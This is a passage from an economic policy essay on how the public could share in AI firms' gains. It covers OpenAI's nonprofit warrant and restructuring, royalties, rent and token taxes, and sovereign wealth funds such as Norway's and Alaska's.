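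The nonprofit also lost something harder to price. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that neither the promise nor the exclusion still holds. Technology that OpenAI could withhold from its largest partner might have been worth a great deal if the company were extremely successful, and almost nothing otherwise.

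### What the warrant pays, and when

In its brief description of the warrant, OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". The price would have to grow by an average of about 16.6% a year until October 2040, since 1.166^15 is about 10.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. In June, Rolfes (2026) pointed out in *An Eye on OpenAI* that investors therefore cannot calculate how much it might dilute their stakes. Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, expected the prospectus for OpenAI's public offering to omit the number too. A few days later, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had submitted the prospectus to the regulator confidentially.

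OpenAI also calls the warrant a right to buy shares at a set price and says the Foundation gets more equity the further the final price exceeds that level. This fits a common arrangement in which the holder pays with some of the shares instead of cash. Suppose the warrant covers 100 shares at ten times the October 2025 price. If the price ends at 20 times, the Foundation gives up half of the shares to pay for the rest and keeps 50. At 11 times it keeps about 9, and at exactly ten times it keeps none. If this reading is right, the Foundation gains almost nothing when the price just reaches the milestone, and gains substantially only if the price rises far beyond it. Taylor's announcement reads more like a grant of free shares, with additional ownership when the company "reaches a valuation milestone".

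It is also unclear when the price must exceed the trigger. OpenAI refers to the price at expiration, while Not For Private Gain paraphrases the trigger as a tenfold increase "within 15 years". If the price passed the trigger but was back below it at expiration in October 2040, the Foundation would get nothing under OpenAI's wording but might already have collected its shares under the paraphrase.

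The table shows what each reading is worth for every $100 of shares the warrant covers, at the October 2025 price. It uses the Black–Scholes formula and assumes no interest or dividends.

| What the Foundation gets | 40% volatility | 60% volatility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free shares, if the price is above tenfold at the end | 24 | 57 |
| Free shares, as soon as the price reaches tenfold | 36 | 72 |
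| The right to buy at ten times the price, at the end | 12 | 41 |

If the shares are free, testing the price on any date makes the warrant worth a quarter to a half more. If the Foundation has to pay for them, an earlier date adds no value under the formula, because a holder does at least as well by keeping the warrant or selling it. The volatility matters more than either term. At 60% volatility, the formula gives only a 1.6% chance that the price ends at more than ten times its starting level, but the average price in those cases is 36 times the starting level.

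The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 is the best evidence of the warrant's size. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of the year and "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares". These rights are probably the warrant, since a Chinese report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as shares and warrants.

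If the warrant itself is worth $26.8 billion, it equals about 5% of the company's value. On the formula's last row, a warrant worth that much would cover 12% of the company's existing share count at 60% volatility and 42% at 40% volatility. But $26.8 billion might instead be the year-end price of the shares the warrant covers, in which case the warrant would be worth only about $3–11 billion. OpenAI's accounts do not show which interpretation is correct. Where's Your Ed At's *Exclusive: OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* found a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability", but that figure combines the two and does not identify the warrant's owner.

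Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the deadline will bias the nonprofit's safety committee toward releasing models quickly. OpenAI's wording makes this a smaller problem for now, since delaying a release by a few months in 2030 would barely reduce the warrant's value if the share price had caught up by 2040. The pressure would be greatest in the last years before the deadline.

### Which outcomes the nonprofit traded

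The imaginary firm's expected value of 500 matches OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, so the example can show when the old and new claims would be equal.

The value of the nonprofit's old claim depends on the total of the limits on investors' returns. The only public figure, $275 billion, comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit and covers the 2023 agreement. One 20% increase brings it to $330 billion. Nobody has published the limits for later investors, but if the next large round, $40 billion by Rolfes's count, had carried Microsoft's sevenfold limit, it would have added $280 billion, for a total of $610 billion.

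Investors would have had to wait for their money, since Rolfes reports that OpenAI does not expect positive cash flow until 2030. A limit of 610 that rises 20% a year for five years reaches 1,518, which is worth 942 today at a 10% discount rate. The next table uses 942 as the limit and gives the nonprofit 2% of everything below it. It assumes the warrant is worth 25, or 5% of the firm, after dilution of the Foundation's own shares.

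| Outcome | Old claim | 26% of the shares | Warrant | New claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 1 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Ordinary success | 10 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Great success | 1,077 | 520 | 0 | 520 |
| Extreme success | 13,077 | 3,640 | 2,500 | 6,140 |
| Expected value | 231 | 130 | 25 | 155 |

In 90% of cases the nonprofit is better off with the new claim. Under the old one it would have received almost nothing unless OpenAI became several times more valuable, and a charity that makes grants has good reason to want money in ordinary outcomes. But the new claim is worth a third less on average, because it pays less in the best outcomes. The loss is larger if the claim is meant as insurance for people who live on wages. If household consumption falls by a quarter in the case of extreme success, the old claim is worth about 514 to a household and the new one about 288.

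These results depend on how long investors would have waited and how thick the tail is. The last column of the next table describes a firm with the same expected value but no chance of extreme success. It has a 40% chance of being worth 50, a 48% chance of 500 and a 12% chance of 2,000.

| Years of 20% increases before payout | Limit in today's money | Old claim, heavy tail | Old claim, thin tail |
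| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 610 | 264 | 173 |
| 5 | 942 | 231 | 134 |
| 12 | 1,733 | 154 | 41 |
| 20 | 3,476 | 113 | 10 |
| New claim, for comparison | – | 155 | 130 |

With the heavy tail, the exchange was fair if investors would have waited about twelve years to be paid. With the thin tail, a little over five years is enough, even though the warrant is then worthless. Any earlier payments to investors would have used up part of their limits and made the old claim more valuable. A higher discount rate also makes the old claim more valuable, because it cancels more of the 20% increase in those limits. At a 15% discount rate, investors in the heavy-tailed case would have had to wait about 24 years for the exchange to be fair.

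If investors had been paid immediately, no warrant could have made the nonprofit's new stake worth as much as its old claim in the heavy-tailed case. Even if a warrant had given it the entire firm in extreme success, and it had kept 26% in the other outcomes, the expected value would have been 234, compared with 264 for the old claim.

The 20% increases therefore caused much of the nonprofit's loss before the restructuring began. If the nonprofit had kept its fixed limits, it would have had a far stronger case for receiving more than 26%. Judging the exchange requires deciding whether to compare the new claim with the nonprofit's rights in 2025 or with its rights before OpenAI agreed to the increases.

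### The dispute over fairness

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit's fair share was more than half of the company. The example gives a similar answer, 53%, if the limits total 610 and investors are paid at once. The nonprofit's share is above half only if the limits are less than about 750 in today's money, or one and a half times the firm's value. His estimate is reasonable for someone who expects both a heavy tail and early payouts, but a heavy tail alone is not enough to support it.

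In November 2025, Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the shares and warrant together came close to the expected value of the nonprofit's old claim, calculated from the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. It thought this unlikely and would otherwise regard the exchange as a loss for the public. Comparing expected values is the right test, but a company's projections are usually a single forecast, which leaves out both the chance of failure and the small chance of extreme success. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public", a judgment that covers control as well as money.

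OpenAI's defense is that the cap made fundraising difficult. Its May 2025 letter warned that better-funded rivals would otherwise overtake it. In the example with a limit of 942, the two claims are equal if keeping the old structure would have cut the chance of each kind of success by a third, raising the chance of failure from 60% to about 73%. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so being shut off from new investors could plausibly have raised its chance of failure by at least that much.

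But the argument better supports changing the form of the nonprofit's claim than reducing its size. According to the letter, investors disliked the old interests because they were not "traditional and easy-to-understand". The nonprofit could have met that complaint by exchanging its right for 46% of the shares, worth 231 in the example. Investors would have ended up with less, and some might have refused. The terms the nonprofit could get then depended on who needed the deal more, and the investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring.

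OpenAI's letter also mentions an independent valuation from 2019, which set the size of the nonprofit's own capped stake. It does not show what the profits above the caps were worth in 2025, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and agreed to let the caps grow.

### The review by the attorneys general

Delaware and California could have gone to court to block the exchange. Delaware hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyze it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Attorney General Kathy Jennings's three aims as fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, the priority of safety, and the nonprofit's control.

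The commitments Jennings announced cover control, safety and the nonprofit's access to OpenAI's technology. None sets a percentage or dollar amount, and the announcement gives no valuation. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", which is weaker than a finding that the price was fair. In the CareFirst case, by contrast, the public could read the range of values that Maryland's adviser calculated.

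OpenAI also says that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. All but one of those directors also joined the new company's board. They had a reason to want terms that investors would accept, though no reason to want a bad deal for the nonprofit.

Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they argue that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Moelis did examine the transaction, so this claim is too strong unless they mean a published appraisal, and there is no sign of one. They also warn investors that a court or regulator could still require OpenAI to hand over more shares. California's attorney general told them that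 an investigation of OpenAI was under way, but they do not say whether it concerns the valuation.

California set a precedent for reopening an approved deal when it reopened Blue Cross's, using WellPoint's stock price as a guide to what the nonprofit's stake was worth. A public offering by OpenAI would similarly indicate what the Foundation's shares are worth. It would not show what the old claim on profits above the caps would have paid, because investors cannot now buy or sell that claim.

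### What the Foundation holds now

The Foundation's own most recent valuation is the $167 billion total in its tax filing, as of December 31, 2025. That total made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University. Most of this is paper wealth, and the Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. 凤凰网 reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

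OpenAI's value has risen since the filing, most recently to a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The last stake OpenAI published for the Foundation was 26%, in October 2025, and Aguilar and Bracy repeated that figure in July 2026. But the company had raised $122 billion in spring 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Unless the Foundation bought shares in that round or had protection against dilution, its stake fell to about 22%. At $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake is worth about $275 billion and a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, excluding the warrant.

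By the same calculation, leaving out shares issued to staff, the share price in November was about 2.1 times its October 2025 level, although the company's total value was 2.5 times as high. The tenfold increase in share price that triggers the warrant would now value the company at about $5.9 trillion rather than $5 trillion, because there are more shares. The share price has to grow about 12% a year to reach ten times its October 2025 level by October 2040.

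## Royalties, revenue shares and rent taxes

Shares, profit caps and warrants all depend on what a firm is worth after it has paid its costs, while a royalty depends only on sales. The table compares a 5% royalty on the imaginary firm with 10% of its shares.

| Outcome | Lifetime revenue | 5% royalty | 10% of the shares | Royalty as a part of the firm's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 400 | 20 | 5 | 40% |
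| Ordinary success | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Great success | 3,000 | 150 | 200 | 7.5% |
| Extreme success | 19,000 | 950 | 1,400 | 6.8% |
| Expected value | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 10% |

The royalty pays four times as much as the shares if the firm fails, and about two-thirds as much in extreme success. Revenue varies less than the firm's value because a failing firm still has customers, even though its owners keep only 12.5 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 74 cents in extreme success. The royalty insures people who live on wages better than cash does, but less well than shares do. If household consumption drops by a quarter in extreme success, the royalty is worth about 71 to the household, compared with 51 for the cash and 80 for the shares.

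The last column shows the burden on the firm, which is heaviest when the firm can least afford it. A royalty can also stop profitable sales. Suppose the firm offers a translation service for $100 a month that costs $97 to run. A 5% royalty turns a $3 profit into a $2 loss, so the firm raises the price or drops the service. If it drops the service, the customers lose it and the public collects nothing. A 10% tax on profit would take 30 cents and leave the service running. Peterson's calculations assume that the labs will eventually keep 25% to 40% of their revenue as cash. At those margins, a 5% royalty would leave most of their sales profitable and put at risk those made close to cost.

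### Oil leases and what bidders know

Governments that own oil and gas often auction the right to drill. The winning company can pay a one-time cash bid upfront or a royalty on what it produces. American offshore leases usually combine the two.

A company that has paid upfront for drilling rights will pump every barrel that sells for more than it costs to extract. If it instead owes a royalty of one-sixth, it keeps only $50 of a $60 barrel, so it leaves a barrel that costs $55 to extract in the ground. An upfront payment avoids this waste, but the government then receives no more from a huge discovery than from a dry hole.

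Cash bids also let the winner keep more of the benefit of what it knows than bids of a revenue share do. *Bidding with Securities* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who compete for a project that needs a $1 million investment. Alice expects it to bring in $4 million if she runs it, and Bob expects $3 million if he does. The highest bidder wins but pays what the runner-up offered. In cash, Bob will bid up to $2 million, so Alice wins and pays $2 million. If they bid a share of the revenue instead, Bob will go up to two-thirds, which leaves him just enough to cover his investment. Alice will go up to three-quarters, so she wins and pays two-thirds of her $4 million, or $2.67 million. The seller gains because Bob's percentage applies to Alice's higher revenue.

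DeMarzo and colleagues generalize this in a theorem that "steeper" claims bring the seller more, whatever the bidders privately expect. If two claims are worth the same to the seller when a particular bidder wins, the steeper one is worth more when a better bidder wins instead. Cash is the flattest claim because it is worth the same whoever pays it. Debt is slightly steeper, shares are steeper again, and a call option is the steepest. The option here gives the seller everything above a set amount, as a profit cap does for the public.

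The form of the bids can make a large difference to the seller's revenue. In one of their calculations, two bidders compete for a project that needs an investment of 100, and each bidder's expected profit is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 110. The better bidder's expected profit averages 80, which is the most the seller could collect on average. The seller collects an average of 50 from cash bids, 58.65 from bids in shares and about 74.5 from bids in call options.

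The steeper a claim on the imaginary firm, the more its value depends on what the managers know and outsiders don't. The table gives the true value of four claims that outsiders would each price at 50.

| What the managers know | Cash | 5% royalty | 10% of the shares | Everything above 9,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm will not fail | 50 | 95 | 118 | 125 |
| The firm will fail | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

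Managers with good news therefore prefer to pay cash. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a seller who accepts any kind of bid and picks the best one afterward receives offers of cash or something close to it, which is the worst result for the seller among all the auctions they compare. A government that invites AI companies to suggest their own ways of sharing the gains is in a similar position. It would do better to choose the kind of claim itself and let the companies compete over the amount.

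The theorem assumes that every bidder must invest the same sum. Che and Kim, in a comment also titled *Bidding with Securities*, show that the ranking can reverse if better projects need more money. Suppose one bidder would invest 100 to get back 130, and another would invest 20 to get back 40. With cash bids, the first bidder can pay up to 30 and the second up to 20, so the first wins and the seller gets 20. With bids in shares of receipts, the first can offer at most 23% and the second 50%, so the second wins and the seller gets 23% of 40, or about 9. With call options, the seller gets nothing. This is a serious problem in AI, where the most promising lab may also be the one that plans to spend the most on computing. Che and Kim add that steep claims can weaken the winner's effort, since more of any improvement goes to the seller.

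The theorem also requires rival bidders, and labs don't bid against each other for permission to build AI. A government could still hold such an auction for something the labs want, such as federal land with a power supply for a data center.

### A tax that shares the costs

Royalties prevent some worthwhile projects because they ignore costs. A rent tax takes costs into account and applies only to economic rent, which is profit above what was needed to attract the investment. In principle, a government can therefore take most of that rent and the investment will still happen.

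Measuring rent directly each year is close to impossible, as Boadway and Keen (2014) explain in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources*, because someone would have to estimate how much every machine and oil field had lost in value. A tax on cash flow gives the same result over the life of a project and needs only records of money paid and received. Sinn (1989) credits the first analysis of it to Cary Brown in 1948. It works as follows:

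1. The government sets a rate, say 25%.
2. Whenever the firm spends money on the project, the government pays 25% of the bill.
3. Whenever the project brings in money, the government takes 25% of it.
4. If the project fails, the government loses what it put in.

Suppose a project costs C and brings in R, both in today's money. Without a rent tax, investors gain R − C. With a 25% rent tax, they gain 0.75 × (R − C), which is positive whenever R − C is. Every project worth doing without the tax is therefore still worth doing with it, and the same holds at any rate below 100%.

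Suppose the imaginary firm must still invest 300 to reach any of its four outcomes. The government's position at a rate of 25% is as follows.

| Outcome | Government pays | Government receives | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 75 | 12.5 | −62.5 |
| Ordinary success | 75 | 125 | 50 |
| Great success | 75 | 500 | 425 |
| Extreme success | 75 | 3,500 | 3,425 |
| Expected value | 75 | 125 | 50 |

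Someone who bought a quarter of the firm by paying a quarter of its costs would have these payoffs, so the cash-flow tax is equivalent to a shareholding without votes. It also avoids the main flaw in Sanders's matching shares. With a 50% cash-flow tax, a project that turns 100 into 150 earns the private owners 25, because the government pays half the cost. Under the matching rule, they would lose 25 on the same project.

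The refund in the second step is essential. If the government took its share of the profits but paid nothing toward failures, investors would turn down the firm's project at any rate above 57%, even though its expected profit is 200. With the refund, they would accept it at 78%.

### Norway's petroleum tax

Norway taxes oil companies at 78%, according to *The petroleum tax system*, a page on the government website Norskpetroleum. Companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22%, then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, which adds about 56 percentage points. Norway no longer charges royalties.

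Since 2022, companies have deducted the full cost of an investment immediately when calculating the special tax. The ordinary tax spreads the deduction over six years. A company with income from other fields that invests 100 kroner saves about 72 kroner in special tax right away and about 6 more over the six years. If a company has too little income to use the special-tax deduction, the state refunds the deduction's tax value the following year. So the state bears about 78 of the 100 kroner and takes 78% of the field's later earnings.

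Companies also can't deduct interest when calculating the special tax, so borrowing doesn't reduce it. When they sell oil to their own affiliates, a public council can set the taxable price, so they can't shift profit out of Norway by selling too cheaply.

The state also owns parts of many fields. According to Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues*, it pays its share of the costs and receives the same share of the income. This ownership divides costs and income in the same way as the tax. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) estimated that the state would receive 686 billion kroner from petroleum that year. Taxes account for about 386 billion, and most of the rest comes from direct ownership and dividends on the state's 67% holding in the oil company Equinor. The money goes into Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

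The balance between the state's share of costs and its share of receipts is easy to upset. When oil prices fell in 2020, Norway's parliament temporarily let companies deduct 124% of their investment from income subject to the special petroleum tax, then 56%. The state was in effect paying 56% × 124% + 22%, or about 91%, of the cost of new projects, but taking only 78% of the receipts. Ignoring interest, a company could break even on a project that earned back about 39 of every 100 kroner invested.

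### Could Norway's tax work for AI?

A cash-flow tax would suit the AI industry in that it applies to almost all of an extreme gain and doesn't require anyone to value the firm. But the government would first have to pay the labs very large sums. At a 25% rate, it would owe about $70 billion toward the $278 billion deficit that OpenAI reportedly projected for 2026 to 2030. Voters who want AI companies to pay more tax may not accept that, however good the deal is on average. The government could instead let the labs carry their losses forward with interest and deduct them from later profits. It would then pay nothing at the start, but a lab that failed would never get to use its losses, so investors would bear more of the risk.

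Boadway and Keen point out that a government can tax resource rents without distortion because resources are fixed in supply and tied to one place. But an AI lab can develop its next model in another country or have a foreign subsidiary own it. AI is also harder to price. Norway can check a company's oil price against a world market, but no market sets a price for Google's use of its own models in its search engine.

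The American corporate income tax already resembles a 21% version of this stake. Businesses can deduct computing equipment immediately, as they would under a cash-flow tax, but the government generally doesn't refund their losses. In practice the government collects much less than 21%. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, and cites estimates that the effective rate was 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. Part of the gap is only a delay, since a company that deducts a data center today can't deduct it again later. Closing the rest of the gap might bring the public more than a 5% gift of shares would, and it wouldn't give the government voting rights.

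### Taxes on tokens and computing

Because the labs have large sales and no profits, most proposals to tax them look like royalties. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed taxes on tokens or computing among the ideas worth studying, although they would cut its own revenue. The idea came from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who think the right tax depends on how far AI has developed. While people do most of the consumption, a tax on the tokens they buy can work. If AI systems come to use a large part of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better, because much of the activity would no longer end in a sale to a person.

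In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) named levies on tokens, computing or revenue as possible responses to unemployment above historical peaks, but said it was not yet ready to advocate any specific policy. Amodei suggested taxing AI companies the same month but did not give a rate or say what the tax would apply to, so he could have meant a royalty, a rent tax or a transfer of shares.

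As Osmonbekov describes it, the bill that three House Democrats introduced in August 2026 would make large AI companies pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, with rates rising once unemployment passed 5%. On the imaginary firm, a constant 3% would raise 12 in failure and 570 in extreme success. The link to unemployment makes the tax better insurance than an ordinary royalty. If mass unemployment tripled the rate for the whole of the extreme case, the public would receive 1,710, more than from a tenth of the shares. The tax would also raise more if jobs disappeared while the labs did only moderately well, whereas a claim based on a firm's value would not.

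Economists disagree about when such a tax should begin. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that the best time to start taxing AI in their model is when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual work. Taxing it earlier would reduce productivity in the model with little benefit to workers. But that timing is chosen for the sake of the labor market. A government that wants a claim on the gains has reason to settle the terms sooner, before the labs know which of them will win.

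Taxes on AI use are also hard to define. Senator Kelly's bill charges for "computational processing", which it measures in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey 2026). If that counts the data going in and out, a one-megabyte picture is 100 units, while a mathematical proof that took a model days to find might be a single unit. Counting tokens comes closer to measuring the work done, but a fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. Fifty cents per million tokens is 5% of a $10 price and 50% of a $1 price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this.

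*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a token tax with a tax on the number of calculations. It concedes that calculations may be easier to audit, but argues that tokens track the value of the displaced work more steadily, because the computing needed to produce the same output can change. It suggests that combining the two might be best. Open-weight models strengthen the case for including computing. A company that runs a free Chinese model on its own machines buys no tokens, but it still has to buy or rent the chips, though it could rent them abroad. Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists such leakage among the main pitfalls of AI taxes.

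### Revenue shares that companies have already agreed to

The US government has negotiated a royalty on AI chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). That December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 chip in China if the government received 25% (Caixin Global, 2025).

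These deals required no valuation and no new tax law, because the companies needed something that only the government could give them. But as of February 2026 the government's 25% share was worth nothing, because Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China, according to its finance chief (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*). The legal basis is also weak, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle* (Sri, 2026) described a plan to route the chips through the United States for a security check, which would help the government collect its share without charging a formal export tax. The royalty also covers only chips sold to one country, so it gives the public no share of what American AI companies earn at home.

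Microsoft receives a much larger royalty, 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz (2026). Peterson's figures for March 2026 imply revenue of about $24 billion a year, which would make the royalty roughly $1.2 billion a quarter. OpenAI was making heavy losses at the time, so Microsoft was collecting a royalty when shareholders could expect no dividend.

In April 2026 the two companies changed the terms so that payments end in 2030 and have a total cap. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the previous agreement, an independent panel had to verify that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence before certain terms changed. A date and a dollar amount are much easier to check. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the cap at $38 billion,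 which at a 20% share corresponds to $190 billion of revenue. Under the more demanding of Peterson's assumptions, OpenAI would take in that much in less than two months of its tenth year.

Microsoft's royalty no longer gives it a share of extreme gains, but its shares in OpenAI do. If the public could bargain as well as Microsoft, it might also want both, with a royalty to provide money in the early years and shares for the unlikely case of enormous success.

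### Steady revenue or extreme gains

A tax on revenue is the easiest of these to collect from a large lab, because the lab already records its sales for investors and auditors. But if a cloud provider sells $100 of a lab's service and passes on $80, the law has to specify which figure counts. A tax on computing is almost as practical, since large data centers are hard to hide, but it charges a useless training run as much as a valuable one of the same size. Profits are the hardest to measure but the best guide to extreme gains.

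Governments with oil often use a royalty and a rent tax together. Boadway and Keen show that this can make sense when companies know more than the government about their costs. The combination also smooths public income. When commodity prices swing, royalties give the government steadier revenue than a rent tax does, according to a mining study published on the site Austaxpolicy, while a rent tax leaves companies with steadier profits.

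A royalty can also capture a share of extreme gains if its rate rises with revenue. Suppose the public takes nothing from the imaginary firm's first 1,000 of lifetime revenue and 13.9% of everything above that. The public then receives nothing in failure or ordinary success, 278 in great success and 2,500 in extreme success. These payoffs are the same as those of the warrant to buy 18.5% of the firm at today's price, and they depend only on a running total of sales.

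If competition eliminated the profit, a firm with 19,000 in revenue and only 50 in value would owe 2,500 that it didn't have, whereas the warrant would pay nothing. If every lab owed the same rate, they would all raise their prices and their customers would bear most of the tax, so the public would be collecting partly from itself. But the businesses that used the most AI would pay the most, and the government could give the money to the people whose work AI had replaced.

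## Public wealth funds and their payouts

A royalty on AI sales or a stake in a lab may bring in nothing for years and then a great deal at once. A public wealth fund turns this uneven revenue into lasting income through rules on deposits, investments and payouts. If the imaginary firm became an extreme success, a 10% stake would pay each American about $4,100 once. A fund that invested the money and paid out 3% a year could give each American about $124 a year indefinitely.

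A public wealth fund can sustain its payouts only if they don't exceed what it earns above inflation. A fund that earns 3% a year above inflation and pays out 3% roughly keeps its purchasing power. If it pays out 5% instead, its purchasing power halves in about 32 years.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway puts the state's petroleum income into its fund, and parliament takes out what it needs to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. Since 2001 a guideline has limited these withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% and has estimated it at 3% since 2017. The withdrawals pay for about a quarter of the national budget, according to *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020* (Skjeseth, 2026).

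NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) put the value of Norway's oil fund at 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September. Withdrawing three percent a year would provide about 660 billion kroner annually, or roughly 118,000 kroner per resident. Norwegians receive the fund's payouts as public services and lower taxes rather than checks.

Norway's fund now grows mostly from its investments. According to *The investments*, a report by NBIM, the central bank unit that runs the fund, returns added 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, while deposits minus withdrawals added only 89 billion. The guideline for spending from the fund lets the government spread its response to a market crash over several years, so that schools and hospitals don't lose money as fast as the fund does. The guideline is not a law, and parliament exceeded it in 2020 to pay for the pandemic.

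### How Alaska's dividend changed

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal. The fund began with a deposit of $734,000 and has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

The rule for paying out the earnings has changed twice:

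1. From 1982, a formula gave residents about half of the fund's average yearly income over the previous five years, in equal checks.
2. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed and the state ran large deficits, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for dividends. Residents got $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve dividends annually, whatever the formula provides.
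3. In 2018 the legislature allowed the state to draw about 5% a year of the fund's average value over five earlier years. The law did not settle how to divide the draw between dividends and the state budget, so legislators negotiate the split every year.

The five-year average keeps the total draw steady. The draw rose gradually from about $3.1 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $3.8 billion in 2026, when it made up about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Payments to residents, however, have varied widely.

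| Year | Payment per resident | Part labeled energy relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | – |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The 2022 payment followed a jump in oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The 2026 payment went to nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office. It therefore cost about $720 million, about a fifth the size of the $3.8 billion draw. A fund can follow its payout rule exactly while the part paid to citizens falls by two-thirds.

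Alaska's legislature has also neglected a rule that it move some of the fund's earnings into the protected principal each year to make up for inflation. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the latest fiscal year, and for the second year in a row the legislature moved none of the earnings (Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026)). The money is still in the fund, but a future legislature can spend it by an ordinary vote.

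### Whether dividends stop people from working

A common objection to paying everyone a dividend is that people will work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this on Alaska in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). No other state paid such a dividend, so they used federal household survey data through 2014 to compare Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched Alaska's employment before the first payment in 1982.

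Alaska's dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, while residents spending their dividends created jobs in shops and services. Consistent with this, employment seemed to fall in industries that sell mainly outside Alaska but not in those that serve residents.

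At about the same time, Alaska also abolished its income tax (in 1980) and spent heavily from its oil revenue, and the comparison can't fully separate the dividend's effects from theirs. The study is most useful for judging payments of around $1,000 to $2,000 a year, and much less so for a dividend large enough to replace a salary.

### Texas, Alberta and Nauru

Texas created its Permanent School Fund in 1854 with $2 million from a land settlement with the federal government. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, counts it as the first sovereign wealth fund. Its money now comes largely from state land and the oil and gas beneath it. The Texas constitution caps the state board of education's distributions at 6% of the fund's average value over four years, and distributions over ten years can't exceed the fund's total return. According to the findings in Sanders's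 bill, the payment to schools for 2026–27 is nearly $5 billion, or roughly $900 per pupil.

The Canadian province of Alberta started its Heritage Fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska. It deposited 30% of its oil and gas revenue at first, cut that to 15% in the 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987. For most of the following decades, it also spent much of the investment income. The province used the money it didn't save to keep taxes low and pay for services. The fund held about C$30 billion in 2025, roughly C$6,000 per resident, compared with about $124,000 per resident in Alaska. The difference is that Alaska's constitution required deposits, while Alberta's legislature could end them by an ordinary majority.

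Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, lost nearly all of its public wealth through bad investments and borrowing. It had saved some of the proceeds from its phosphate sales in trusts worth more than A$1 billion at their peak, or over A$100,000 per person. The government put money into office towers, hotels, an airline and a London musical that closed within weeks. It also borrowed against the trusts' property to cover its deficits, which let it spend the fund without openly withdrawing from it. In 2004 creditors took over the buildings.

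### Selling the risky asset or keeping it

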